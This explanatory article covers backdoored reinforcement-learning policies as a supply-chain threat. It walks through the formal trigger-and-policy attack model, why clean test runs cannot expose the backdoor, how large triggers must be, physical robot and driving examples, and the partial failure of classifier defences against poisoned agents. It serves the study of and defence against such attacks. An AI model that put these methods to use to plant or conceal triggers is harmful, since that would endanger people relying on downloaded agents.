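# Backdoored reinforcement-learning policies as a supply-chain threat

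## Policies, pretrained agents and hidden triggers

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation. It produces a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that turns the program's observations into actions. A backdoored policy performs well until a secret signal, called the trigger, appears in its observations. It then takes harmful actions that its publisher built in.

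Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an autonomous car whose owner downloads a driving policy from a party she has no grounds to trust. The car drives normally until an attacker puts a special sticker within the camera's view. The policy then produces quite different actions, such as crashing the car. The owner could not have discovered this in her earlier test drives, because the sticker was absent.

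The car is hypothetical, and the closest physical tests use small wheeled robots. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) reports attacks with printable triggers on a TurtleBot3, a research robot, and *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) claims the first backdoors to carry over from a simulator to real robotic hardware. Most of the other evidence comes from Atari games, simulated control and gridworlds, which are test environments where the agent moves between squares on a grid.

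### Basic concepts, on a small task

Bharti and colleagues use a toy task simple enough to work out by hand. An agent (the program that acts) starts at a fork and can go left or right. Going right earns 1 point immediately but leads to a dead end with no more points. Going left earns nothing on the first step, but every further step left earns 1 point, without end.

The state is the true situation of the environment at a given moment, and the observation is the information about it that the agent receives. In the toy task, the state is the agent's location, and the observation consists of two numbers, the agent's position along the path and a second reading that stays at zero in ordinary operation. For a self-driving car, the state includes the road and the traffic, while the observation is a set of camera images. A sticker in front of the camera changes the observation but not the road.

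The points are the rewards. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode (one run of the task from start to finish), with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward on the first step, r₁ the reward on the second, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly future rewards lose weight. With γ = 0.9, going right at the fork yields a return of 1. Going left yields 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to γ/(1 − γ) = 9. With γ = 0.99, going right still yields 1, while going left yields 99.

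A policy, written π, maps each observation to an action or to a probability for each possible action. Its value function V^π(s) is the agent's average return if it starts in state s and follows π. Under the best policy for the toy task, with γ = 0.9, the fork has a value of 9 and the next place on the left has a value of 10. The dead end has a value of 0 under any policy.

A policy for a task of this size could be a short table, but a policy that acts on camera images is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large number of adjustable values called weights. Policy-gradient training is a common way to set them. It runs the current policy many times and records the return that followed each action. It then adjusts the weights to make actions with better-than-expected returns more probable and the others less probable, and repeats.

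Suppose that, in the toy task, the publisher has built the policy to go left at the fork when the second reading is zero and right when it is high. An attacker then only has to raise the reading once, on the first step, to send the agent into the dead end and reduce the return from 9 to 1. The agent receives a reward of 1 on that step, where the correct action would have given 0, so a user who watched only the rewards would at first see an improvement. Bharti and colleagues point out that a triggered step can have a good immediate reward as long as it leads to a much worse state.

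### Backdoors, adversarial examples and malware

IARPA's *TrojAI*, a US intelligence community research programme on detecting backdoors, calls them "Trojans". In its definition, the attacker trains the AI system to attend to a specific trigger in its inputs, and the system behaves correctly whenever the trigger is absent. The trigger should be rare in normal operation, because accidental activation would make users suspicious, and the attacker should be able to control it where the system operates. Researchers studied such attacks first and most often in image classifiers, but IARPA explicitly includes game-playing agents trained by reinforcement learning.

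*Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors*, a 2024 post on the security research blog Bentham's Gaze, gives a laboratory example of an agent playing the Atari game Breakout. When a grey square of 3 × 3 pixels appears in the top left corner of the screen, the agent stops playing normally.

A backdoor is hard to find because the response to the trigger is spread over the same weights that produce normal play. No line of code tests for a grey square, and nobody can yet tell a weight's purpose from its value. Ordinary testing does not help much either, because there are far too many possible images to try and only the attacker knows which one matters.

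An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often very slightly, so that a model with no backdoor gets it wrong. The publisher did nothing improper. The weakness is a by-product of training, and the attacker has to search for it afterwards, usually by probing the model or a similar one. With a backdoor, the attacker plants the weakness in advance and chooses both the trigger and the response, so the trigger can be simple, printable and reliable. Users can't always tell the two apart, because a policy that fails on a doctored image may have either a backdoor or an ordinary flaw.

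Malware in a model file is a separate threat. Many models come as pickle files, a Python format that can contain instructions as well as data. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns that such a file can run arbitrary code as soon as the user loads it. Hugging Face, which runs the largest public repository of models, therefore lists the outside functions that each pickle file calls and advises users to load models only from people and organisations they trust. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* quotes the security researcher Karlo Zanki on two malicious packages, which he thought looked more like a trial of a new method than an active attack. He also noted that the platform's scanner relies on a blacklist of dangerous functions. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) says that people who download models from public sources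 have "little to no protection" against malicious files.

However, all of these measures concern code, and a backdoored policy does not need to contain any. Its publisher can store the weights in a format that holds only numbers, such as safetensors, which Hugging Face introduced as an alternative to pickle. The file will then pass any malware scan because it contains no malware, but the backdoor will still be in the weights. Users who have secured their downloads against malware may therefore still be exposed to backdoors.

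### Why users take policies from others

Developers use pretrained policies mainly because training a policy for a complex task takes far more computing power and data than running it. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026), an open driving model, was trained on 80,000 hours of multi-camera video, or more than a billion images. The finished model runs on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. A small firm can afford that card but has no realistic way to collect the video.

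In 2022 Bharti and colleagues described dependence on other people's policies as a future possibility, but in driving it has already partly arrived. NVIDIA now offers a model three times as large, Alpamayo 2 Super, which it refined with reinforcement learning and released under a licence that permits commercial use and redistribution. NVIDIA says developers have downloaded the Alpamayo family more than 500,000 times. Nothing suggests that these models contain a backdoor, and their publisher is a known company with a reputation to lose. NVIDIA intends the larger model mainly as a teacher that runs in data centres and whose outputs developers use to train smaller in-car models. A backdoor in the teacher would have to survive that training to affect a vehicle.

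The supply of agents trained purely by reinforcement learning is smaller. The team behind Stable-Baselines3, a widely used library of training algorithms, keeps a collection of more than 150 trained agents on Hugging Face. CleanRL, a similar project, has published agents there for Atari games such as Pong, Breakout and BeamRider. These agents are for teaching and research, and a backdoor in one that plays Pong would harm nobody. They matter here because researchers test most attacks and defences on agents of this type.

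LeRobot is an open-source library that hobbyists and laboratories use to train robot arms and share the results. In *LeRobot*, Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues (2026) count hundreds of models contributed by users. Most of these models learned by imitating human demonstrations, and the researchers note that users do not typically upload the library's reinforcement-learning policies. So most publicly available policies that control physical machines were not trained by reinforcement learning alone, and most public policies that were trained that way play games. Results on backdoored Atari agents therefore apply to the robot policies only by analogy.

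Downloading is easy in all of these cases. With Stable-Baselines3, a single function call fetches a trained agent from Hugging Face. The agent comes with a description, evaluation results and a video of it performing the task, but these don't rule out a backdoor. The uploader's software produces the results and the video before the upload, in an environment the uploader chooses. The publisher of a backdoored policy can post truthful scores, since the policy performs well without the trigger. The Stable-Baselines3 documentation includes advice to make sure the organisation behind a download can be trusted. The reason given is the risk from pickle files, but the advice applies equally to the weights.

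Some users end up with a policy that others have trained without looking for a finished one. They rent cloud computing or rely on an outside simulator, both of which *Beware Untrusted Simulators* describes as normal practice in applied reinforcement learning. Others build on a published checkpoint (a saved copy of a trained network). *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) says that practitioners take such checkpoints from GitHub, Hugging Face and TorchHub and change them as little as possible, because even small changes can noticeably reduce performance. This is sensible engineering, but it also means that whatever was in the checkpoint tends to stay there.

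Much of the research on defences assumes a user with few options. For example, *BehaviorGuard* (2026), which proposes a way to monitor policies in operation, assumes that the defender receives only the final policy and lacks the resources to retrain it. Retraining from scratch would remove a backdoor that exists only in the weights, but a user with the resources to do so would have had little reason to download the policy.

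### Three measurements

Three figures are needed to describe how well an attack or a defence works. All three are averages over many episodes.

Clean performance is a backdoored policy's return when no trigger appears, compared with a backdoor-free policy's return on the same task. It indicates whether the backdoored policy would pass a user's tests.

The attack success rate is the share of triggered steps on which the policy takes the action the attacker wants. It measures control over single actions but not the consequences of those actions.

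The loss of return under the trigger is the gap between what the policy earns in the clean environment and what it earns in the triggered environment, the same task with the attacker's trigger added. As a proportion:

loss = (clean return − triggered return) / clean return

Where returns can be zero or negative, as in Pong, a difference in points is safer to report than a percentage. Bharti and colleagues measure the gap from the best return any policy could achieve in the clean environment. In their formal model, a backdoored policy achieves that return whenever the trigger is absent, so measuring from the policy's own trigger-free return gives the same gap.

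The following numbers are invented and describe a clean driving policy and three backdoored ones in a simulator. A sticker triggers each backdoor, and the attacker wants the car to brake hard.

| Policy | Clean return | Attack success rate | Triggered return | Loss of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 100 | 3% | 99 | 1% |
| A | 99 | 98% | 94 | 5% |
| B | 99 | 4% | 12 | 88% |
| C | 55 | 98% | 6 | 89% |

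The policy without a backdoor has an attack success rate above zero because traffic sometimes requires hard braking whether or not the sticker is present. A backdoored policy's success rate is hard to interpret without this baseline.

Policy A brakes almost every time the sticker is in view, so the attack's success rate is close to perfect. But the attack does hardly any damage, because the sticker appears on empty streets, where braking delays the car by only a few seconds.

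Policy B brakes on only 2 of every 50 triggered steps, barely more than the honest policy does. But it brakes when a lorry is close behind, and the collision ends the episode. As at the fork in the toy task, one wrong action at the wrong moment can lose nearly the whole return. Policy B would look practically harmless in an evaluation that reported only attack success rates.

Policy C has a high success rate and causes heavy damage, but it is the least dangerous of the three backdoored policies in practice because it drives so badly without the sticker that a user would discard it after the first test drive.

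The loss of return also depends on when and how often the trigger appears, and the attacker decides both. A small loss in an experiment may mean only that the experimenters showed the trigger at harmless moments.

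## The attack defined: a published policy and its trigger

Bharti and colleagues define an attack in which the attacker prepares a pair (π†, f). The attacker publishes the backdoored policy, π†, and keeps the trigger function, f, private. The trigger function determines what to add to the agent's observation at each moment. Earlier research on backdoored policies was experimental, and Bharti and colleagues present theirs as the first formal definition of the attack.

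They model the task as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action. Each state is a list of D numbers, every reward lies between 0 and 1, and the agent chooses from a finite set of actions. Without a trigger, the agent perceives the state exactly as it is. At each time step t, the following happens:

1. The environment is in its true state sₜ.
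2. The attacker takes the history of states so far, s₀ to sₜ, and works out the trigger f(s₀, …, sₜ). This can be zero, which means no trigger.
3. The agent perceives the sum of the two, s†ₜ = sₜ + f(s₀, …, sₜ).
4. The agent picks an action a†ₜ by applying π† to s†ₜ.
5. The environment gives a reward and moves to its next state, and both depend on the true state sₜ and the action a†ₜ.

The trigger therefore affects the world only through the agent's choice of action. The return under attack is the ordinary return with one change inside the policy:

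V(π, f) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, π(sₜ + f(s₀, …, sₜ))) ]

Here R is the reward and E is the average over many episodes. Because f takes the whole history as its input, the attacker can choose when to attack, for example by waiting until a car has reached a fast road. The policy π† has no memory, but the agent's behaviour under attack can depend on the past because the trigger depends on it.

Bharti and colleagues place two restrictions on f, and their defence needs both. The trigger may point only in directions along which clean observations vary little or not at all, and the triggered observations must stay below a certain size on average, although individual triggers may be large. *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (Gao, Zou and colleagues, 2024) adopts the definition almost unchanged for groups of agents that share their policies. It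 splits f into components, so each malicious policy hides only a fragment of the backdoor.

### Why clean test runs cannot reveal the backdoor

The attacker starts from an optimal policy π*. Let T be the set of all states that π* can reach in the clean environment, however rarely. The stealth condition is that π† equals π* everywhere in T. Outside T, π† may do anything, as long as it is smooth in the sense explained below.

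Suppose a user runs π† in the clean environment. The first state lies in T, so π† chooses its action with the same probabilities as π*. The second state then has the same distribution as it would under π*, so it also lies in T, and the same reasoning applies to every later step. A recording of the whole run therefore has exactly the same probability distribution as a recording of a run of π*. Any check that uses only such recordings, whether by average score, statistical test or experienced observer, will flag both policies equally often, no matter how many runs are recorded.

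The argument depends on the user staying within clean play. A tester who fed artificial observations to the policy would leave T and would have a very small chance of finding the trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) defines two stricter cryptographic standards that cover such testers. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honest one by querying it, and white-box undetectable if this holds even when the algorithm has a complete description of the model. The paper gives constructions that meet both standards. A policy that satisfies only the stealth condition of Bharti and colleagues may fail the black-box standard, since a single query at the right point would expose it.

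The argument also depends on the trigger lying outside T. If the attacker instead chose a natural event that occurs in one of every 10,000 clean episodes, testing would eventually work. A user would need about 30,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing the event at least once, and would then have to recognize that the one bad episode was not just bad luck.

Exact equality with an optimal policy is an idealisation, because trained networks are rarely optimal. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* requires only that the backdoored policy's value be close to that of a clean policy, meaning one trained by the same algorithm without interference. On Half Cheetah, a simulated running task, the backdoored policy scored 1,628 on average and the clean one 1,736. Each figure had a standard deviation of roughly 100, so the gap was about as large as the ordinary variation. Enough runs could in principle establish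 such a gap, but the user would need a clean policy for comparison, and a user who already had one would not need to download another.

### How large a trigger has to be

The smoothness assumption limits how quickly the policy's behaviour can change as its observation changes. A policy is L-Lipschitz if, for any two observations s and s′,

‖π†(s) − π†(s′)‖₁ ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖₂

The left side is the sum of the absolute changes in the action probabilities. The right side is the straight-line distance between the two observations multiplied by a constant L, where a small L means a smooth policy.

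This implies a minimum size for the trigger. Suppose the policy is certain to go left at s and certain to go right at s + f. The probability of left falls from 1 to 0, and the probability of right rises from 0 to 1, so the left side of the inequality equals 2. The distance between the two observations is the size of the trigger, ‖f‖₂. Hence 2 ≤ L · ‖f‖₂, or

‖f‖₂ ≥ 2/L

An attacker who wants to shift only a probability p from one action to another needs a trigger of size at least 2p/L. Meeting this bound is necessary but not sufficient, because even a large enough trigger has no effect unless π† contains a matching response.

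Size in this sense is a poor guide to visibility. Bharti and colleagues use a version of Breakout in which each observation is four 84 × 84-pixel images, or 28,224 numbers. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), turning a 6 × 6 patch from black to white in all four images has size 12. Changing every pixel by one grey level out of 255, which nobody would notice, has size 0.66. If L is 4, the minimum is 0.5, and both changes exceed it.

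Ordinary policy networks do not seem to be very smooth. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2024) compares policies trained with and without a built-in limit on this constant. The standard network for the Atari game Pong lost when the image was changed almost imperceptibly. In a second task, swinging up a pendulum and balancing it, a perturbation of size 0.11 was enough to stop the standard network from keeping the pendulum upright. A network with a limit of 4 withstood the same perturbation and scored almost as well in normal operation (−157 against −153). None of these networks had a backdoor, and the limit applies to raw network outputs rather than action probabilities, so the figures cannot be used directly in the formula. But they suggest that L is often large for standard networks, in which case 2/L offers little protection.

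A user could demand a smooth policy, but the publisher chooses the network, and computing its exact Lipschitz constant is intractable for networks of realistic size. Some methods estimate an upper limit, but the simplest overestimate the constant considerably, which shrinks the guaranteed minimum trigger size.

Smoothness can also conflict with the stealth condition. Barbara and colleagues note that the best policy for the pendulum switches abruptly between pushing one way and the other. In tasks like this, a policy cannot be both smooth and optimal everywhere in T, so the definition fits such tasks only approximately.

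### The toy task, step by step

The attack on the toy task, outlined earlier, illustrates every part of the definition. Let F be the fork, G the dead end, and B the agent's observation at the fork when the attacker has raised the second reading. No sequence of actions leads to B in the clean environment, so π† can go right at B and still meet the stealth condition.

| | Step | True state | Agent perceives | Action | Reward |
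|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | F | F | left | 0 |
| Clean | 1 and later | left side | left side | left | 1 each |
| Triggered | 0 | F | B | right | 1 |
| Triggered | 1 and later | G | G | any | 0 |

In the triggered run, the attacker adds f(F) = B − F on the first step and nothing afterwards. That step earns 1 and forfeits γ/(1 − γ), a net loss of 98 at γ = 0.99. With rewards between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 here, so the step reduces the return by almost as much as any attack could.

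The damage depends heavily on the discount factor γ. At γ = 0.999 the agent forfeits 999. At γ = 0.5 both routes are worth 1, so the attack does no damage, and below that value going right is the better choice. More generally, a single triggered step reduces the agent's expected return by the difference between the value of the state and the value of taking the wrong action there. An attacker with only one chance will therefore wait for a state where this difference is large, such as a fork where the agent cannot turn back.

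Clean testing is useless in this task because nothing is random. Every clean run is identical, so runs after the first add no information. The smoothness assumption only determines how far B must be from F. If L is 0.5, the attacker has to raise the second reading by at least 4.

### Attackers with other aims

Under an older definition, a backdoored policy is two policies in one. In *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021), the policy plays to win until an opponent makes a certain move, then plays to lose as quickly as possible. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence, still uses this form. It differs from the pair (π†, f) mainly in where the memory is kept. Wang and colleagues use a network with memory, so the policy can keep losing for many steps after a brief trigger. Bharti and colleagues' policy returns to optimal play as soon as the trigger disappears, and lasting harm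 occurs only if the agent is in a bad position by then.

Wei, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers*, consider an attacker who wants to maximise his own reward function. For instance, he may want a delivery robot to go to a particular place and not care how well it otherwise performs. He has less information than the attacker in Bharti and colleagues' definition, where f takes the full sequence of true states. He receives only partial observations of the system, and his trigger has a finite memory that can store the most recent ones.

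The trigger itself works differently too. It leaves the agent's perception alone and changes how the environment responds to actions, for example by putting a motor slightly out of step. Stealth then has two parts:

- **The disturbance is small.** No transition probability may change by more than a small constant d.
- **The policy is nearly optimal.** Without the disturbance, π† must achieve at least a share 1 − ε of the best possible return.

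Wei and colleagues tested the attack on a robot in a simulated 6 × 6 grid with two kinds of target, worth 20 and 2 points, and traps that subtracted 10. The attacker saw the robot's position 80% of the time and aimed to minimize its return. With ε = 0.2, the policy's return was 13.49 without the trigger and 1.27 with it, a 91% drop. In a variant where the attacker gained from traps and from the 2-point target, the robot's return fell to −1.40 and the attacker's was 4.73.

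With ε = 0, which required a fully optimal policy, the triggered return was 7.67. Unless several policies tie for best, this policy is the honest one, and 7.67 is roughly the return a robot without a backdoor would get under the disturbance. Only the further drop to 1.27 is attributable to the backdoored policy. The disturbance itself was substantial. The robot normally moved as intended 80% of the time, and the attacker could reduce this to 40%. Wei and colleagues give d as 0.2, which matches the change in the chance of slipping to each side but is only half the change in the chance of moving as intended.

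It is debatable whether this is a backdoor in the usual sense, because the policy has no dormant behavior. It acts the same way in a given state whether or not the trigger is active, and the disturbance can only take the robot to places it could already reach. The attacker has chosen a policy that is fragile in a way he can exploit, for example because its route passes close to traps. Clean tests can therefore detect a shortfall in return of up to ε, but only if the user knows what return a good policy would achieve.

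A third aim is to make the agent behave unsafely while still succeeding at its task. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent receives a cost signal alongside the reward and must keep its total cost below a set limit. *PNAct* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines a backdoored policy as one that follows the best safe policy when the trigger is absent and the best unsafe policy when it is present. The attack is effective if the cost with the trigger exceeds both the limit and the cost without it. The attack is stealthy if the cost without the trigger stays within the limit and the reward with the trigger is at least as high as without it.

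They tested this in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks where an agent must reach a goal while avoiding hazards. The trigger was five vases in a particular arrangement. In one typical case, the average cost rose from 22.6 to 45.9, against a limit of 25, while the reward rose from 15.9 to 21.7. The usual measure of damage, loss of return, therefore can't detect this attack, and someone who monitored only the return would have recorded a 37% improvement.

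Guo and colleagues report results for 45 combinations of task, training method and trigger frequency, 40 of which met both criteria. But the criteria compare only averages and don't account for how widely the results vary. One attack qualified as effective with an average cost of 25.5, just above the limit, and a spread of about 25 in either direction. The evidence that such backdoors are possible in simulation therefore comes mainly from the clearer cases.

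### What the attacker still needs at deployment

Publishing π† does no harm in itself. Under each of these definitions, the attacker has to act again once someone is using the policy, and for that he needs:

- a deployed copy that he can reach, which is not a given when anyone can download the policy anonymously;
- a way to put the trigger before the agent, or, in the attack of Wei and colleagues, to disturb its environment;
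- enough information about the situation to choose a damaging moment, unless the trigger can simply stay in place.

The second requirement is usually the hardest to judge, because the formula s + f makes it look easier to meet than it is. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker can drive a car into another car's camera view but cannot make a landmark disappear. In one experiment, Bharti and colleagues write the trigger directly into an unused byte of a game's memory. An attacker with that access to a real machine could probably do damage without a backdoor. A backdoor is more useful to an attacker who can place an object in a public space but cannot touch the agent's software.

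The robot tests in *Beware Untrusted Simulators* used this weaker kind of access. The trigger was physically present in front of the robots' depth cameras. A wheeled robot then accelerated through an intersection and crashed, and a second robot carrying a ball to a table turned sharply and dropped the ball. A user who controls everything within the robot's view, as in a closed warehouse, is less exposed to such an attack than one whose robot works in the street.

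The person who activates the trigger does not have to be the publisher. In *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025), any opponent who knows about the backdoor can exploit it in a competitive game. The opponent adds to its own policy a small network that decides when to make the trigger moves. Training rewards this network for the opponent's gains and penalises it for every step it spends on the trigger, since frequent use would attract attention. Others can thus learn the trigger after publication, and a trustworthy publisher who then discovers the backdoor cannot remove it from copies already in use.

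## How it differs from data poisoning in supervised learning

In supervised learning, a model learns from examples labeled with the right answer, such as photographs of road signs labeled with the name of each sign. A classifier is a model trained this way to sort inputs into categories. An attacker can plant a backdoor in a classifier by data poisoning, which means altering the examples someone else uses to train it.

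A published policy with a backdoor differs from a poisoned classifier in two respects that are easy to run together. The attacker supplies a finished model rather than data, and the model chooses actions rather than labels. Either can occur without the other:

| | The model assigns labels | The model chooses actions |
|---|---|---|
| **The attacker supplies data** | An attacker adds photographs of stop signs with a sticker, labelled as speed limits, to a public collection. A firm trains its sign classifier on the collection. | An attacker tampers with a driving simulator. A firm trains its own policy there, and the policy learns to swerve when a sticker appears. |
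| **The attacker supplies a finished model** | An attacker publishes a sign classifier that reads a stop sign with a sticker as a speed limit. | An attacker publishes a driving policy that crashes the car when a sticker appears. |

The attack that Bharti and colleagues define belongs in the bottom right cell. It shares some features with a downloaded classifier, which is in the same row, and others with a policy that the user trained in a tampered simulator, which is in the same column.

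### Finished models in supervised learning

Research on the case in the bottom left cell predates any research on backdoored policies. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a user who either pays an outside party to train a classifier or downloads one and adapts it. The user checks the model's accuracy on examples the trainer has never seen and rejects the model if its accuracy falls below a target. The attacker is otherwise unrestricted and can add training examples, change the settings of the learning algorithm or write the weights by hand. The paper contrasts this with earlier research on poisoning, which typically let the attacker influence only a fixed proportion of the data.

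One experiment used backdoored detectors for US traffic signs. With a small sticker on the sign, they classified 90% to 94% of stop signs as speed-limit signs, depending on the sticker. Their average accuracy on clean signs was between 87% and 90%, compared with 90% for a detector without a backdoor.

Gu and colleagues then simulated a user who downloads a backdoored US model and retrains its last layers on Swedish signs. The resulting model was 74.9% accurate on clean signs and 61.6% accurate on signs with the trigger. A comparison model, retrained from a US model without the backdoor, was 70.2% accurate on signs with the trigger, so part of the backdoor had survived retraining. The effect grew when they first manually strengthened the neurons in the US model that responded to the trigger. In one version, accuracy fell to 45.1% on signs with the trigger and was about 4 points lower than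 the comparison model's on clean signs. An attacker who could only supply training data could not have made that adjustment.

BadNets also examined how people obtained models at the time. The most popular source, the Caffe Model Zoo, listed 39 models. A checksum (a short code computed from a file) lets users confirm that a download matches what the publisher uploaded, but 22 entries had no checksum. One popular model did not match its checksum, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned this. A correct checksum would not have exposed a malicious publisher, who would have computed it from the backdoored file.

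### What the publisher controls and the user lacks

Attackers who poison data usually work within a budget. Cui, Han and colleagues (2024), in *BadRL*, write it as

altered steps ≤ ε · T

where T is the number of steps in the training run and ε is a small fraction. A step counts as altered if the attacker has changed the observation, the action or the reward. The limit exists because someone else is running the training and may inspect it from time to time.

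Such budgets can be very small. *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) altered 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%, and its backdoored Atari policies took the attacker's chosen action on 99% to 100% of triggered steps. Cui and colleagues later ran the same method with roughly an eighth of that budget. On Breakout, the attack success rate was only 27%, and the policy lost 3% of its return. Their own method reached 100% with the smaller budget but needed a more elaborate trigger.

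A publisher has no reason to keep the amount of poisoning small, because the user never sees the training run. The only constraint is that the policy must still perform well when the trigger is absent, and Cui and colleagues say heavy poisoning can damage that performance. The percentages in the research literature therefore show how little poisoning is enough, but they don't limit how much a publisher can use. A publisher can also change the learning algorithm and the design of the network, which even the stronger of the two attackers in *TrojDRL*, a company that trains the agent for a client, could not do.

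The user has no training data to search for suspicious examples. According to the final report of IARPA's TrojAI programme, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the programme concentrated on examining models after training because organisations that acquire models from others often cannot see the training data. It did not cover defences that look for poisoned examples.

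Someone who downloads a policy can usually run it in a clean environment, and these runs take the place of the held-out examples in *BadNets*. But unlike the Swedish traffic signs in that paper, the runs do not come with correct answers that the user could use to retrain the model.

All of this follows from receiving a finished model, and it would be just as true of a sign classifier.

### What changes when the model acts

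An image classifier's training set normally exists before training begins, so an attacker can add a trigger to some of the images in advance and needs no access during training. In reinforcement learning, the agent generates its own experience, and each action affects what it observes next. The attacker therefore has to interfere with the environment, or with the exchange between environment and agent, during training.

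The attacker also has to make sure the agent meets the trigger often enough to learn from it. In one TrojAI task, an agent crossed a grid to a goal square while avoiding lava squares, and the trigger was a cross of five lava squares within its view. Randomly placed lava was unlikely to form such a cross, so the team generated grids in which the agent was certain to see one. The exception is offline reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from a fixed log of past experience. Cui and colleagues mention a 2022 attack that changes the rewards in such a log, which is much closer to ordinary data poisoning.

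An attacker can teach a classifier that a stop sign with a sticker is a speed limit by labeling its picture "speed limit". A reinforcement-learning agent also has no labels for the correct action, so the attacker has to reward the harmful one. In the lava task, the team rewarded the agent for reaching the goal under normal conditions and for stepping into the lava of the cross once it had seen the trigger. Reese and colleagues regard the altered reward as the most important difference between a clean and a poisoned environment, and say that changing the reward alone is often enough.

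The damage takes time to develop. A classifier's error is complete as soon as it gives the wrong label, and Cui and colleagues point out that one output has no effect on the next input. A policy's error changes the situation it will face afterwards, and in the toy task the fatal step even earned a point. Kiourti and colleagues measured the delay in Breakout by showing the trigger continuously until the agent lost a life:

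| Breakout policy | Average triggered steps before losing a life |
|---|---|
| Backdoor with one target action | 24 to 26 |
| Backdoor with random actions | 20 |
| No backdoor | 723 |

In Breakout, twenty steps is roughly the time between two hits of the ball. Random actions did as much harm as a single chosen action, because the agent loses a life if the paddle is in the wrong place when the ball comes down.

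This contrast is weaker when a classifier is part of a larger system. A misread stop sign can send a car through a junction and may lead to a collision several seconds later. But there the car's controller turns the wrong label into a sequence of actions, whereas a backdoored policy chooses the actions itself.

A wrong action does far more damage at some moments than at others, as at the fork in the toy task, so the attacker gains from choosing when to show the trigger. Cui and colleagues estimated this damage in a simulator and showed the trigger only in states where it was among the highest. In Pong, showing it on 4.7% of steps removed the policy's entire return, while the *TrojDRL* method used 12.5% of steps and removed 88%. In Breakout, 0.5% of steps were enough to remove 85% of the return. An attacker can also choose which stop sign to deface, but that choice doesn't affect how the classifier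 handles the next sign.

An image classifier classifies each image separately, so its trigger has to fit into one image, whereas a policy's trigger can extend over many steps or consist of another agent's moves. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) describes triggers that take tens or hundreds of steps to complete, and treats a patch in a single image as the special case of length one. The number of possible triggers grows quickly with length. If another agent has four possible moves, there are four possible one-step triggers and more than a million ten-step ones. A defence that examines observations one at a time may miss a multi-step trigger because each observation can look normal on its own.

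Finally, a stop sign has one correct label, but a situation in a game often has several acceptable actions. While the ball in Breakout is still rising, moving the paddle left may be as good as keeping it still. Such ties affect both the attacker and the defender. Cui and colleagues prove that, if each targeted state has only one best action before poisoning, a policy can always take the target action under the trigger and still play optimally without it. If several actions tie for best, they can guarantee only that the target action will be among the best after poisoning, so the agent might choose another.

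Several actions can be equally good in the same situation, so an odd action is not necessarily a wrong one. To judge it, the defender would have to estimate its long-term consequences. Some training methods also produce a value network that makes such estimates, but *PolicyGuard* assumes that defenders typically have no access to it. Even if the publisher supplied one, the defender would have no more reason to trust it than to trust the policy.

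### Do defences for classifiers fail on policies?

Kiourti and colleagues concluded that existing defences for classifiers are not effective in reinforcement learning. *PolicyCleanse* (2022) similarly states that methods for reconstructing an image classifier's trigger do not seem to apply, because the dynamics of agents and environments are too complex. *PolicyGuard* describes the classifier defences that operate during deployment as having limited efficacy. The original evidence is thinner than these statements suggest, because Kiourti and colleagues considered only three defences, using Breakout policies with a 3 × 3 patch as the trigger.

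They did not run spectral signatures, a method that looks for training examples with statistically unusual activations (the outputs of the network's neurons), removes them and retrains the model. They argued that it could not work because it needs the training data, which the user does not have if the trainer is the attacker. Retraining is also a problem, because training in the same environment might reintroduce the poison, and supervised training needs correct answers, which only the suspect policy could supply.

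Activation clustering needs the training data too, but they tried it anyway. It takes all the inputs for which a model gives a particular output and sorts their activations into two groups. If the model has a backdoor, one group should contain the clean inputs and the other the triggered ones. This did not happen. Kiourti and colleagues offer two explanations:

- **Triggered inputs were too rare.** They made up only 0.025% of the training data, too few to form a group of their own.
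- **The policy seemed to have two ordinary reasons for the same action.** Clean images already filled both groups. Even when 10% of the images contained the trigger, these images ended up inside one of the clean groups.

The triggered images did separate when the activations were split into three groups instead of two, so the activations contained the signal. But a defender who did not already know which images contained the trigger would have had no reason to choose three.

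Neural Cleanse needs no training data. For each possible output, it searches for a small change to the input that makes the model produce that output. On the policy with a single target action, it found a patch close to the real one, and Kiourti and colleagues accept that a defender could arguably claim to have detected the trigger. As they had expected, it failed on the policy that responded with random actions, because that trigger does not lead to any one output.

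Of the three defences, they rejected one on paper, one failed, and one worked on one of two attacks. They judged the results by looking at images from a single game and report no detection rates. Two of the obstacles come from reinforcement learning itself, because retraining is difficult without correct answers and a policy can have several reasons for one action. The other obstacles also apply to supervised learning. The lack of training data would be just as serious for someone who had downloaded a classifier, and random responses are not specific to policies, since Gu and colleagues had already built a sign classifier that gave random wrong labels.

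A later study qualifies the negative result for activation clustering. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, found that a policy's activations differ when a trigger is present, even if the trigger blends into the scene. They detected the difference with a simple classifier trained only on samples from a clean environment. This method doesn't require the publisher's training data, but the user must still be able to read the network's activations.

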